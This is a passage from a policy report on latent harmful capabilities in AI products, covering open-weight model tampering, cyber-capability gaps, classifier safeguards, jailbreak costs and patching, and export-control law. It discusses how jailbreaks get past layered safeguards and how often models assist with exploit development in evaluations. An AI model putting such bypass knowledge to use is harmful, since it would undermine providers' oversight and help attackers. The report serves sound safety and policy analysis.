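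The second reason is somewhat stronger than the comparison suggests, because the team did not retrain the rival models and so probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The first reason is less well supported. The training dataset was small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. The researchers used simple supporting software, and they did not try to teach the model the dangerous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of its pre-training data. OpenAI was also judging its own product. In July 2025 it had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so o3 was no longer the most worrying model available for comparison.

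Wallace and colleagues also noted that comparing each release only to the models already available could miss a series of small improvements that together bring open-weight models to a dangerous level of capability. They therefore recommended judging a model's absolute capability as well.

### What has changed since August 2025

The weak cybersecurity result understates what further training can now do. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, released in June. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai attributed all the improvement to more reinforcement learning and artificial practice environments. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超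 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

It is not clear how much of this came from training on hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically on security tasks, while eWeek describes its hacking skills as emergent, meaning they arose from more general training. Either way, the same base model supported two very different levels of skill.

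Z.ai may have succeeded where OpenAI's researchers had not because its base model is almost six times as large as gpt-oss-120b and it could draw on another year of progress in training methods. Z.ai is also one of China's leading AI developers, so its success doesn't show that a criminal group could do the same. But a criminal group can now download the trained model, because Z.ai has released the weights.

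### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

For attackers who cannot train a model themselves, the best model they can download matters most. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that testers give an open-weight model a set of tasks, find the earlier closed model that performed about as well, and count the months between the two release dates.

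AISI used two kinds of task. The first was a set of 70 short exercises, ranging from problems that a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that need ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each exercise. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The second was a set of simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", a company network of about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

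AISI gives the network result less weight because it comes from fewer tests, and a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. The simulated networks also have no defenders. But AISI made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' full ability, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The estimate covers only cybersecurity, not biological weapons.

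The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model was less capable.

Measuring the gap in months can understate the difference in ability when closed models improve suddenly, as they did in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump. Later in July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due to become public. They found a wide gap between it and the leading US models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The table shows their results; the 76% average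 for US models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, outer safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for building attacks on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws for which the model gained full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average steps completed in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

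Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had managed six or seven. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The evaluation was preliminary, and the overall rating of Kimi K3's hacking skill came from a single benchmark, the V8 test.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or carry out attacks during the tests. CAISI had seen something similar in more detailed tests of GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, even when testers added a known jailbreak. Yet it never refused in ten long tasks that involved building an exploit, which resemble ordinary security work. CAISI did not remove the model's trained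 refusals, so its results are only a lower bound on how easily someone with the weights could misuse the model.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may be weaker at hacking than at general work because of how Moonshot trained it. A US official has accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, that is, training Kimi K3 on the stronger model's answers. Fable's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so its answers would contain little advanced hacking for Kimi K3 to learn. This explanation is conjecture and rests on a disputed allegation. If it is right, safeguards on a hosted model also limit what competitors can learn from it.

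Newer evaluations have concentrated on GLM-5.3. In October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at the research group Epoch AI, found that it matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the two estimates don't show that the gap has widened. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average gap of four months in general ability, which suggests that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in most other work.

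A model that trails the leaders can still be dangerous. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 complex attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used about $1,000 of computing to work out the flaws from the fixes and build an attack that could steal passwords from anyone who opened a web page.

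GLM-5.3's safeguards were also weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but the government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also found safeguards that allowed exploit development.

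Closed models have moved ahead again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. Two OpenAI models, tested with their cybersecurity safeguards off, broke into it in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed to do. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, one could do the same during 2027.

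AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to fix their systems using the best closed models before attackers have anything similar. Lawfare argues, more radically, that governments should put less effort into safeguards and export bans and more into securing computer systems, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". The evidence supports the emphasis on defence. It also indicates that restrictions on closed models have some value, since a delay of several months is useful if defenders use it to repair software.

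### What a regulator may infer

Further training can recover only capabilities that the base model already has or can easily learn. If experts remove a base model's refusals, train it intensively on a dangerous task and still get poor results, a cooking app built on that model is unlikely to be a serious threat in that field. Testing the base model once would then be more useful than testing every app built on it. For open-weight models, the test should give refusals almost no weight, because TamperBench shows how little tampering they withstand. Refusals should count for more in a hosted product, because its provider can limit retraining and check the retrained model.

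A finding that a base model is weak holds only for the amount of further training that was tried. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so a regulator who had tested GLM-5.2 as released and assumed that the base could do no better would have been wrong within two months. Such a finding should therefore state how much training the testers tried, what tools they gave the model and when they tested it. It should also lapse when someone publishes a much stronger version or when better training methods become widely available. The amount of computing used, which some laws set as a threshold for modified models, is a poor guide here because removing refusals takes very little.

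The best open-weight model also limits what a rule for individual apps can achieve. As long as GLM-5.3 is free to download, an app's model adds to the danger only if it is better than public models at some harmful task, or if the app's maker has taught it a skill those models lack.

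## How easily does prompting recover them?

Users of a hosted product can't retrain the model or switch off the systems around it. They can only change their prompts, so reaching a hidden ability takes prompts that get past every safeguard at once. Skilled testers have usually found such prompts, but on the best-defended products this now takes hours or days of expert work, and the provider can fix the weakness afterwards.

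### The layers of defence

Providers first decide who gets access to what. OpenAI runs trusted-access programmes for vetted security researchers and life-science organisations. Members get help with some work that is unavailable to other users of GPT-5.6, a family of models from 2026, but OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests. OpenAI is also more cautious with accounts it considers higher-risk.

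Classifiers then check the conversation, in two tiers for GPT-5.6. A fast classifier decides whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or hacking. If it does, a slower model trained to reason about safety identifies what kind of threat the answer might pose and blocks high-risk answers. In two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, another classifier monitors the network's internal activity as the model writes. If this activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer until a separate check clears or blocks it.

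The model may also refuse by itself. OpenAI trains these refusals separately from the classifiers, so that a prompt that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other.

When a classifier flags a request as dangerous, a product can return nothing or, like Fable 5, let a weaker model answer, so that a user with an innocent question still gets some help. By August 2026, that weaker model was Claude Opus 5.

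The last layer is review after the conversation. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that a classifier run at this stage can be larger and more accurate because no user is waiting for it. Anthropic also paid outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a jailbreak and hired companies to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets.

Each layer of safeguards misses some cases. On deliberately difficult test cases, OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

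### The safety margin

Requests range continuously from clearly harmless to clearly dangerous, and a classifier has to block everything past some point. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets that point low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this range of requests a "safety margin", and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

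In a fuller account in July 2026, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the first two. The first is prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply. The second is high-risk work that professionals also do, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. Whether such work is a crime depends on who is asking and whether they have permission, which the wording of a request can't establish. The third is lower-risk work, such as finding software flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic would prefer to allow this work but still blocks a large fraction of it, and these blocks make up most of the safety margin. The fourth is ordinary defensive work, such as debugging, which the classifiers sometimes block by mistake.

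An example with invented numbers illustrates the downside of a wider margin. Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score from 0 to 100. It receives 10,000 requests about computer security, of which 9,900 are harmless and 100 are dangerous. The provider chooses the score at which blocking starts, and a lower score means a wider margin.

| Scores the classifier blocks (invented figures) | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed |
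|---|---|---|
| 80 and above (narrow margin) | 99 | 20 |
| 50 and above | 495 | 5 |
| 20 and above (wide margin) | 1,980 | 1 |

Lowering the classifier's threshold from 80 to 50 stops 15 more dangerous requests and adds 396 false alarms, or about 26 for each dangerous request stopped. Lowering it from 50 to 20 stops only four more and adds 1,485 false alarms, or about 371 for each. At a threshold of 20, 95% of the requests the classifier blocks are harmless.

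The last step may still be worthwhile if an attacker needs many answers. Suppose they need 20, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. They would need about 100 attempts with the narrow margin and about 2,000 with the wide one, and the classifier would block all but 20 in each case. A provider that reviews its traffic would be much more likely to notice an account with nearly 2,000 blocked attempts than one with 80.

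Anthropic faced this choice with biology. It launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results. The alternative, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), was to delay the model for weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, which in tests cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. The trade-off in the table is therefore not fixed, because a classifier that better distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones can raise fewer false alarms without missing more dangers. But Fable 5 still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic concedes that professional biologists can't yet use it for research.

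Trained refusals involve a similar trade-off. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98.9% of harmless biology prompts, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, but it responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe prompts, down from 95.8%.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks never reach a dangerous ability. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets an answer to a request inside the safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for repeatedly getting accurate, harmful information.

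The calculation in the example above does not hold if the attacker has a universal jailbreak. The 20 attempts are then no longer independent, and the attacker may get all 20 answers with almost no blocked requests for the provider to notice.

Developers concentrate on universal jailbreaks because they expect serious misuse to take many exchanges. OpenAI argues that serious hacking with a model takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, so the effort would rise steeply for an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one. Anthropic made a similar argument about weapons in 2025, assuming that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It acknowledged that its safeguards gave less protection if a little help was enough.

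AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that narrow jailbreaks are still dangerous in high-risk fields. This objection is probably stronger for hacking than for biology, because a single answer containing a working exploit for widely used software could do a lot of damage, while an attacker using biology would still need months of laboratory work.

Companies and hackers also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes Anthropic's denial. The disagreement matters in practice because the US export order of June 2026 came after Amazon researchers reported a bypass that Anthropic considers minor. Anthropic and several partners have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

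### How much expert time it takes

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of testing on models released up to October 2025. The institute's testers posed as attackers and found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The institute compared how long an expert needed to get two leading systems, released six months apart, to answer requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

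Biology is one of the best-defended subjects, so these figures don't apply to others. Davies contrasts about five hours of work for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. The UK AI Security Institute also found that a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The main factor was how much effort the developer had put into safeguards, so an app's maker can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

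Attackers and developers have both made progress in 2026. In February the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which suggests that hours of human work may become a poor measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. Its experts also tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, they found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools on its own.

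Resistance to jailbreaks can rise or fall from one model to the next. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own collection of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI found lower resistance in the next pair of models and had to adjust when they refuse. OpenAI rates both of those models as Critical for hacking, the highest level in its safety framework, so resistance fell when safeguards mattered more than before. A safety result for one version of a hosted model is therefore weak evidence about the next.

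### What a failed attack proves

If testers search for a jailbreak and don't find one, they have a rough lower bound on the effort an attacker would need, but they haven't shown that the ability can't be recovered.

Before May 2025, 405 invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version of Anthropic's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Suppose every hour of testing has the same chance of success, λ. The probability of finding nothing in T hours is then:

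$$P(\text{no jailbreak in } T \text{ hours}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

If prompting attempts succeed independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of no success in T hours is e^(−λT), which is about 5% when λ is 3/T. On that assumption, 3,000 hours of prompting without a success rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above one per 1,000 hours.

The weak point is the assumption that every hour of testing is equally productive. Anthropic later held a public challenge that used similar classifiers to protect answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got through all eight. Each of those four took at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. The large pool of volunteers included a few people who were much better at the task than the typical tester. Anthropic also cautioned that the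 classifiers in its products were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they might be easier to beat.

The winning answers were less detailed than those of a model without safeguards. On checklists of important details, they averaged about 4.8 points over the eight questions, compared with 7.0 for the unguarded model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that jailbreaks often make a model less useful, but notes that participants moved on as soon as they passed a question. The UK testers found answers nearly as good as an unguarded model's, which is a reason not to rely on this effect.

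Some testers now measure effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. AI Frontiers reports that a universal jailbreak got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings can be true because FAR.AI ruled out only cheap attacks of the kinds it tried. A cost of $14,000 is a serious obstacle for a teenager, but not for a criminal group or a government.

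### Patching a hosted model

The provider of a hosted model can repair its safeguards after someone breaks them. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from past attacks, which it split by date. It had a language model write many variations on the earlier attacks and retrained a classifier on those variations. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it one or two hours, although installing it in a product could take days.

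The repair also raised false alarms on a set of difficult but harmless biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. False alarms rose again in June 2026, when Anthropic retrained Fable 5's classifier to stop the technique in the Amazon report. The new version blocked that technique more than 99% of the time but interrupted more ordinary coding. A provider that responded to every report this way would gradually make its product less useful, unless it also made the classifier better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, as Anthropic later did for biology.

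Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. In 2025 it predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available for at most one day in every five to ten. Repeatedly losing access would be a real obstacle for someone who needs weeks of steady guidance, but someone who needs only one answer could wait until a jailbreak is available.

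Nobody can patch every downloaded copy of an open-weight model, so a jailbreak that works on one will keep working. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

### When the model is inside someone else's app

In product B, the cooking or tutoring app on a rented model, the provider and the app's maker share control of the safeguards.

The maker of a cooking app might write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, that tells the model to discuss only cooking. Like a trained refusal, a system prompt works only as long as the model follows it, and a jailbreak may defeat both. But the system prompt doesn't alter the provider's classifiers, which run on the provider's servers and can check a request from the app like any other.

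Whether they do so depends on the provider. The UK AI Security Institute warns that some ways of connecting to a model leave out certain safeguards, which can create weaknesses that are hard to fix. Anthropic said in 2025 that it tested whether its safeguards worked consistently across its products, and that it would review them before offering a model in a new kind of product. It also committed to documenting how its models met the same standard on a partner's systems, but kept the details confidential. OpenAI (2026) updated its safety documentation on April 24 with information on developers' access to GPT-5.5. A regulator who wants to know how well a cooking app is protected therefore has to ask how the app connects to the model, because a test of the provider's own chat product may not apply to the app.

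Fine-tuning on even harmless data can erode a model's refusals, and Anthropic lists fine-tuning as a form of access that may make safeguards harder to enforce. Classifiers that read text should work as before, but those that monitor the model's internal activity may not, because fine-tuning changes that activity and OpenAI has to tune these classifiers separately for each model.

Account checks are also less useful because the provider's customer is the app's maker, and thousands of users may reach the model through that one account. Unless the maker gives the provider a way to tell users apart, the provider may be unable to distinguish one persistent attacker from many ordinary users. Suspending the account would cut off the app for all of them.

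Kumma, the talking teddy bear that explained how to light matches, illustrates the limits of this shared control. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of their classifiers concern weapons and serious hacking. A classifier for those risks isn't designed to stop a conversation about matches, which would be harmless with an adult. FoloToy, the bear's maker, knew that its customers were children and was better placed to add a suitable filter. The safeguard that finally worked was OpenAI's power to cut off a customer, which it used only after the toy was on sale. The case is good evidence that a maker can neglect its share of the safeguards, but it reveals little about weapons risks.

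A maker with modest needs can avoid much of the problem by renting a less capable model. A jailbreak would then have fewer dangerous capabilities to recover, and the recipes would probably be just as good.

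## How do end-use and catch-all export controls work?

Export law has long dealt with ordinary goods that a few buyers could use to make weapons. A small steel fermenter, for example, can grow yeast for a brewery or bacteria for an attack. Governments publish technical descriptions of the most sensitive goods and regulate the rest according to what the buyer will do with them. The second method seems well suited to AI products with latent capabilities, because it wouldn't restrict a cooking app unless someone wanted it for an attack. But it works only if the seller can find out who the buyer is and what the buyer intends, and the makers of mass-market software usually can't.

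### Which items a rule covers, and what triggers it

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the Export Administration Regulations to control exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or similar uses. The regulations include the public Commerce Control List, which gives each item a classification number and a technical description. A list-based control requires a licence because an item meets one of these descriptions. For example, one entry covers certain fermenters that hold 20 litres or more. An exporter can check the fermenter's capacity and the destination to learn whether the sale needs a licence.

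An end-use control requires a licence because of how an item will be used or who will use it. A catch-all control is an end-use control that also covers items that are not on any control list. For example, a 10-litre fermenter is too small to be listed, so the seller can normally ship it without a licence. But the sale needs a licence if the seller knows that the buyer will use the fermenter to make a biological weapon. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) points out that many people think only of the list, although unlisted items of US origin are still subject to end-use and end-user rules.

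A single export control can be both list-based and end-use, because the items it covers are separate from what triggers its licence requirement. The trigger may be the item's technical description, destination, use or user, and a rule can combine these with a long list of items, a short list or no list. The US rule on military end uses in China, for example, depends on the use but covers only a supplementary list of goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) continues a set of rules that control advanced chips by description and also control exports for supercomputers and chip factories. A government could likewise list AI models by their measured abilities and require a licence only for certain users.

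### The US rules on weapons and military use

Most US end-use controls are in Part 744 of the regulations. They apply to items "subject to" the regulations, which broadly means goods, software and technology that are in the United States or come from it, and some foreign products made with American content or technology.

The oldest of these controls concern weapons of mass destruction. An exporter needs a licence for any item, however ordinary, if it knows the buyer will use the item to develop or make chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. Similar rules cover nuclear explosives and missiles, but their terms are narrower for some countries.

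The military controls vary more. For Russia and Belarus, the rule on military end uses covers every item subject to the regulations, while for China it covers only items on the supplementary list. A stricter rule on military intelligence covers all items if the exporter knows they are for the intelligence or reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. Part 744 also contains the Entity List, which names companies and institutions that exporters need a licence to supply, often even with unlisted goods.

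One provision applies to people instead of goods. US citizens, residents and companies need a licence to support foreign weapons programmes or military intelligence, even if they use only items the regulations don't cover. An American engineer who knowingly helped a foreign biological weapons programme fine-tune a Chinese open-weight model could break the law without exporting anything. This focus on people fits the evidence on latent capabilities, since removing a model's refusals takes little effort but making it more skilled at a dangerous task takes expertise.

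### What the exporter has to know

An end-use control would be easy to evade if it applied only to exporters who had proof of the buyer's plans. The regulations therefore define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. The government can infer this awareness if the exporter consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

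BIS publishes a set of "red flags" to help exporters apply this standard. A buyer may be vague about what the product is for, refuse the usual installation and training, or offer cash for something expensive that most customers would finance. The product may also not suit the buyer's business, and BIS gives the example of a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers. An exporter who sees a red flag has to look into it, and should hold back the sale or apply for a licence if the doubt remains. If there are no red flags, the exporter can generally accept what the customer says.

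A catch-all control burdens exporters less than a list does. Every seller of a listed item has to classify it and check whether the sale needs a licence, and BIS can fine a company for an unlicensed shipment even if the company made an honest mistake. A catch-all doesn't affect most sales. But it requires exporters to judge people's intentions, which is harder than checking an item's specifications, and a careful firm may turn away harmless customers because it can't be sure about them.

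General AI models weaken some traditional red flags. A small bakery that ordered a powerful computer in the 1990s looked suspicious, but a bakery that rents a frontier model today may want help with its accounts. Latent capabilities make the problem worse. A tutoring company that doesn't know its app contains a capable hacking model has no reason to wonder why a foreign security agency wants a copy.

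In January 2025, BIS published a red flag for American cloud companies that train an advanced AI model for the US subsidiary of a foreign firm and then hand over the weights, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). A cloud company can watch for this because it has a contract with the customer and a large training run is easy to notice. No one has as much information about a person who downloads an app.

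### Is-informed letters

The government sometimes knows about a risk that an exporter has no way to discover. Several provisions in Part 744 allow BIS to tell a company directly that it needs a licence. BIS can do this by sending a single company an is-informed letter that specifies the exports covered. The company then needs a licence for those exports regardless of what it knows about its customers, even if it thinks the government is wrong about them.

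HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that BIS has increasingly used these letters, and that Nvidia received at least one in 2025 about products for China. One of the chips affected that year was the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the published performance limits. BIS restricted the chip without first changing the control list.

This speed is useful for AI, since a new model's abilities may surprise even its developer. However, a letter binds one company but not its competitors, may remain secret, and can skip much of the scrutiny a general rule would receive. The head of BIS told a House committee that the June 2026 letter to Anthropic had needed no review by other agencies (S&P Global, 2026). That letter relied partly on the military intelligence provision, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), although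 it applied to a product on sale to the general public.

### The European and Japanese versions

The European Union's dual-use law, Regulation 2021/821, has a list of controlled items and two catch-alls. Article 4 covers unlisted dual-use items that may be for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for missiles that could deliver them. It also covers unlisted items for certain military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military goods.

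Article 4 leaves less of the decision to the exporter than the US rules do. The exporter needs a licence if the national authority has told it that the goods are or may be for one of these uses. If the exporter is aware of such a use, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require one if the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use. Under the US rules, an exporter that knows of such a use needs a licence, and it must work this out without waiting for an official to tell it.

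Article 5 is a separate catch-all for unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may help a government repress its people or seriously violate human rights. It is of limited use for latent capabilities because it applies only to items "specially designed" for covert surveillance. A general assistant that could analyse thousands of intercepted messages was not designed for that purpose, so Article 5 would not cover it, though it would cover a spying product built on the same model.

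Japan revised its catch-all control in October 2025. The control already covered unlisted goods that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, with a few exceptions such as food and timber. Exporters have to consider both the use and the user, and the trade ministry publishes a list of foreign organisations that call for particular care. For goods that might contribute to conventional weapons, exporters to most countries previously needed a licence only if the ministry told them so. They now have to check the use and user themselves for goods that the ministry considers especially sensitive. The ministry can also now require a licence for exports to trusted partner countries, which it had largely exempted, if it suspects that the goods will be re-exported.

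Japan's revision is a useful example for AI because it requires more checking for more sensitive items. A government could require developers to investigate the customers of a few highly capable models. For other models, developers would have to respond only when an official contacts them.

| Rule | Items covered | Trigger | Who must know what | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US list-based control | Items that meet a published description | Description, usually with destination | The exporter must classify the item correctly | Falls on every seller of a listed item |
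| US rules on weapons of mass destruction | All items subject to the regulations | Use in such a weapon | The exporter must know of the use or be aware of a high probability | Watching for red flags; a licence only for suspect sales |
| US rule on military intelligence | All items subject to the regulations | Use or user in certain countries | The exporter must know of the use or user | The same, with more checks on customers |
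| US is-informed letter | Items described in the letter | The government's notice | The government must identify the risk | Heavy for one company, none for its competitors |
| EU Article 4 | Unlisted dual-use items | Weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses | An exporter who is aware must tell the authority, which decides | Reporting, then waiting for a decision |
| EU Article 5 | Unlisted items designed for covert surveillance | Repression or serious human rights violations | The same, based on the exporter's own checks | Investigating how a customer will use the product |
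| Japan's revised catch-all | Nearly all unlisted goods for weapons of mass destruction; selected goods for most checks on conventional weapons | Use, user or official notice | The exporter checks use and user; the ministry can step in | Greatest for the selected goods |

### Two attempts to apply end-use rules to AI

In a May 2025 policy statement on chips used to train AI models, BIS warned that a model trained for a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo could serve military intelligence or a programme for weapons of mass destruction. Part 744 could require a licence for the chips if someone knew that the model was for such a purpose.

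The statement described several ways this could happen. A chip seller might know that a foreign cloud company would train the model for a prohibited user. A cloud company might already own the chips and later use them for that training. Or an American might provide services that helped the training. In each case the licence requirement depends on how someone will use the finished model, two steps after the sale of the chips.

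A chip seller may struggle to find all of this out. The cloud company may not know either, since a customer who trains a general model can decide afterwards what to use it for. A Chinese developer could truthfully describe its model as a general assistant, and the military could adopt it a year later. The statement applied the knowledge standard to a product whose final use might be undecided when the exporter had to choose whether to sell.

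The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 depends on facts that are easier to check. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new § 744.24 requires a licence to export certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to particular companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, regardless of what they use the computing power for.

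The rule counts computing power as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance. To find a chip's score, one multiplies the operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the threshold works out as:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{989 \times 16} \approx 758 \text{ chips}$$

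This is a low threshold for leading developers, who train base models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, but it is far above what anyone needs to remove a model's refusals. The rule may therefore slow the development of new base models in China but have almost no effect on people who tamper with existing ones.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among several buildings that share resources as a single network. The rule also applies to the chips after the first sale. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company. That change of use can require a new licence, even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already supplying such customers have 90 days to obtain one. The coverage of changes after the sale may be the most instructive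 part of the rule for AI products, since their capabilities can also change after the sale.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It relies on businesses for enforcement. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule instructs data centres, chip factories and exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including on who owns them. Checking ownership can be difficult when a company uses several subsidiaries, but banks and exporters are more familiar with that task than with predicting what a customer will do with a general AI model.

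Both measures concern chips. The November rule also formally abolished the 2025 list entry for the weights of advanced closed models, which BIS had already declined to enforce. That leaves US officials mainly with end-use controls and is-informed letters for general AI models.

### How the rules fit three AI products

As before, product A is a hosted general assistant, product B is a cooking or tutoring app that runs on a rented hosted model, and product C is the same app with an open-weight model on the device.

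With product A, it is unclear whether any export takes place, because the weights usually stay on servers in the United States. Foreign users get access to a capability without possessing the technology, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations. It took a similar view of software on a US server, as long as foreign users could not download it or receive controlled technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, concludes that the November rule narrows this position but does not entirely overturn it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the question unsettled for AI models.

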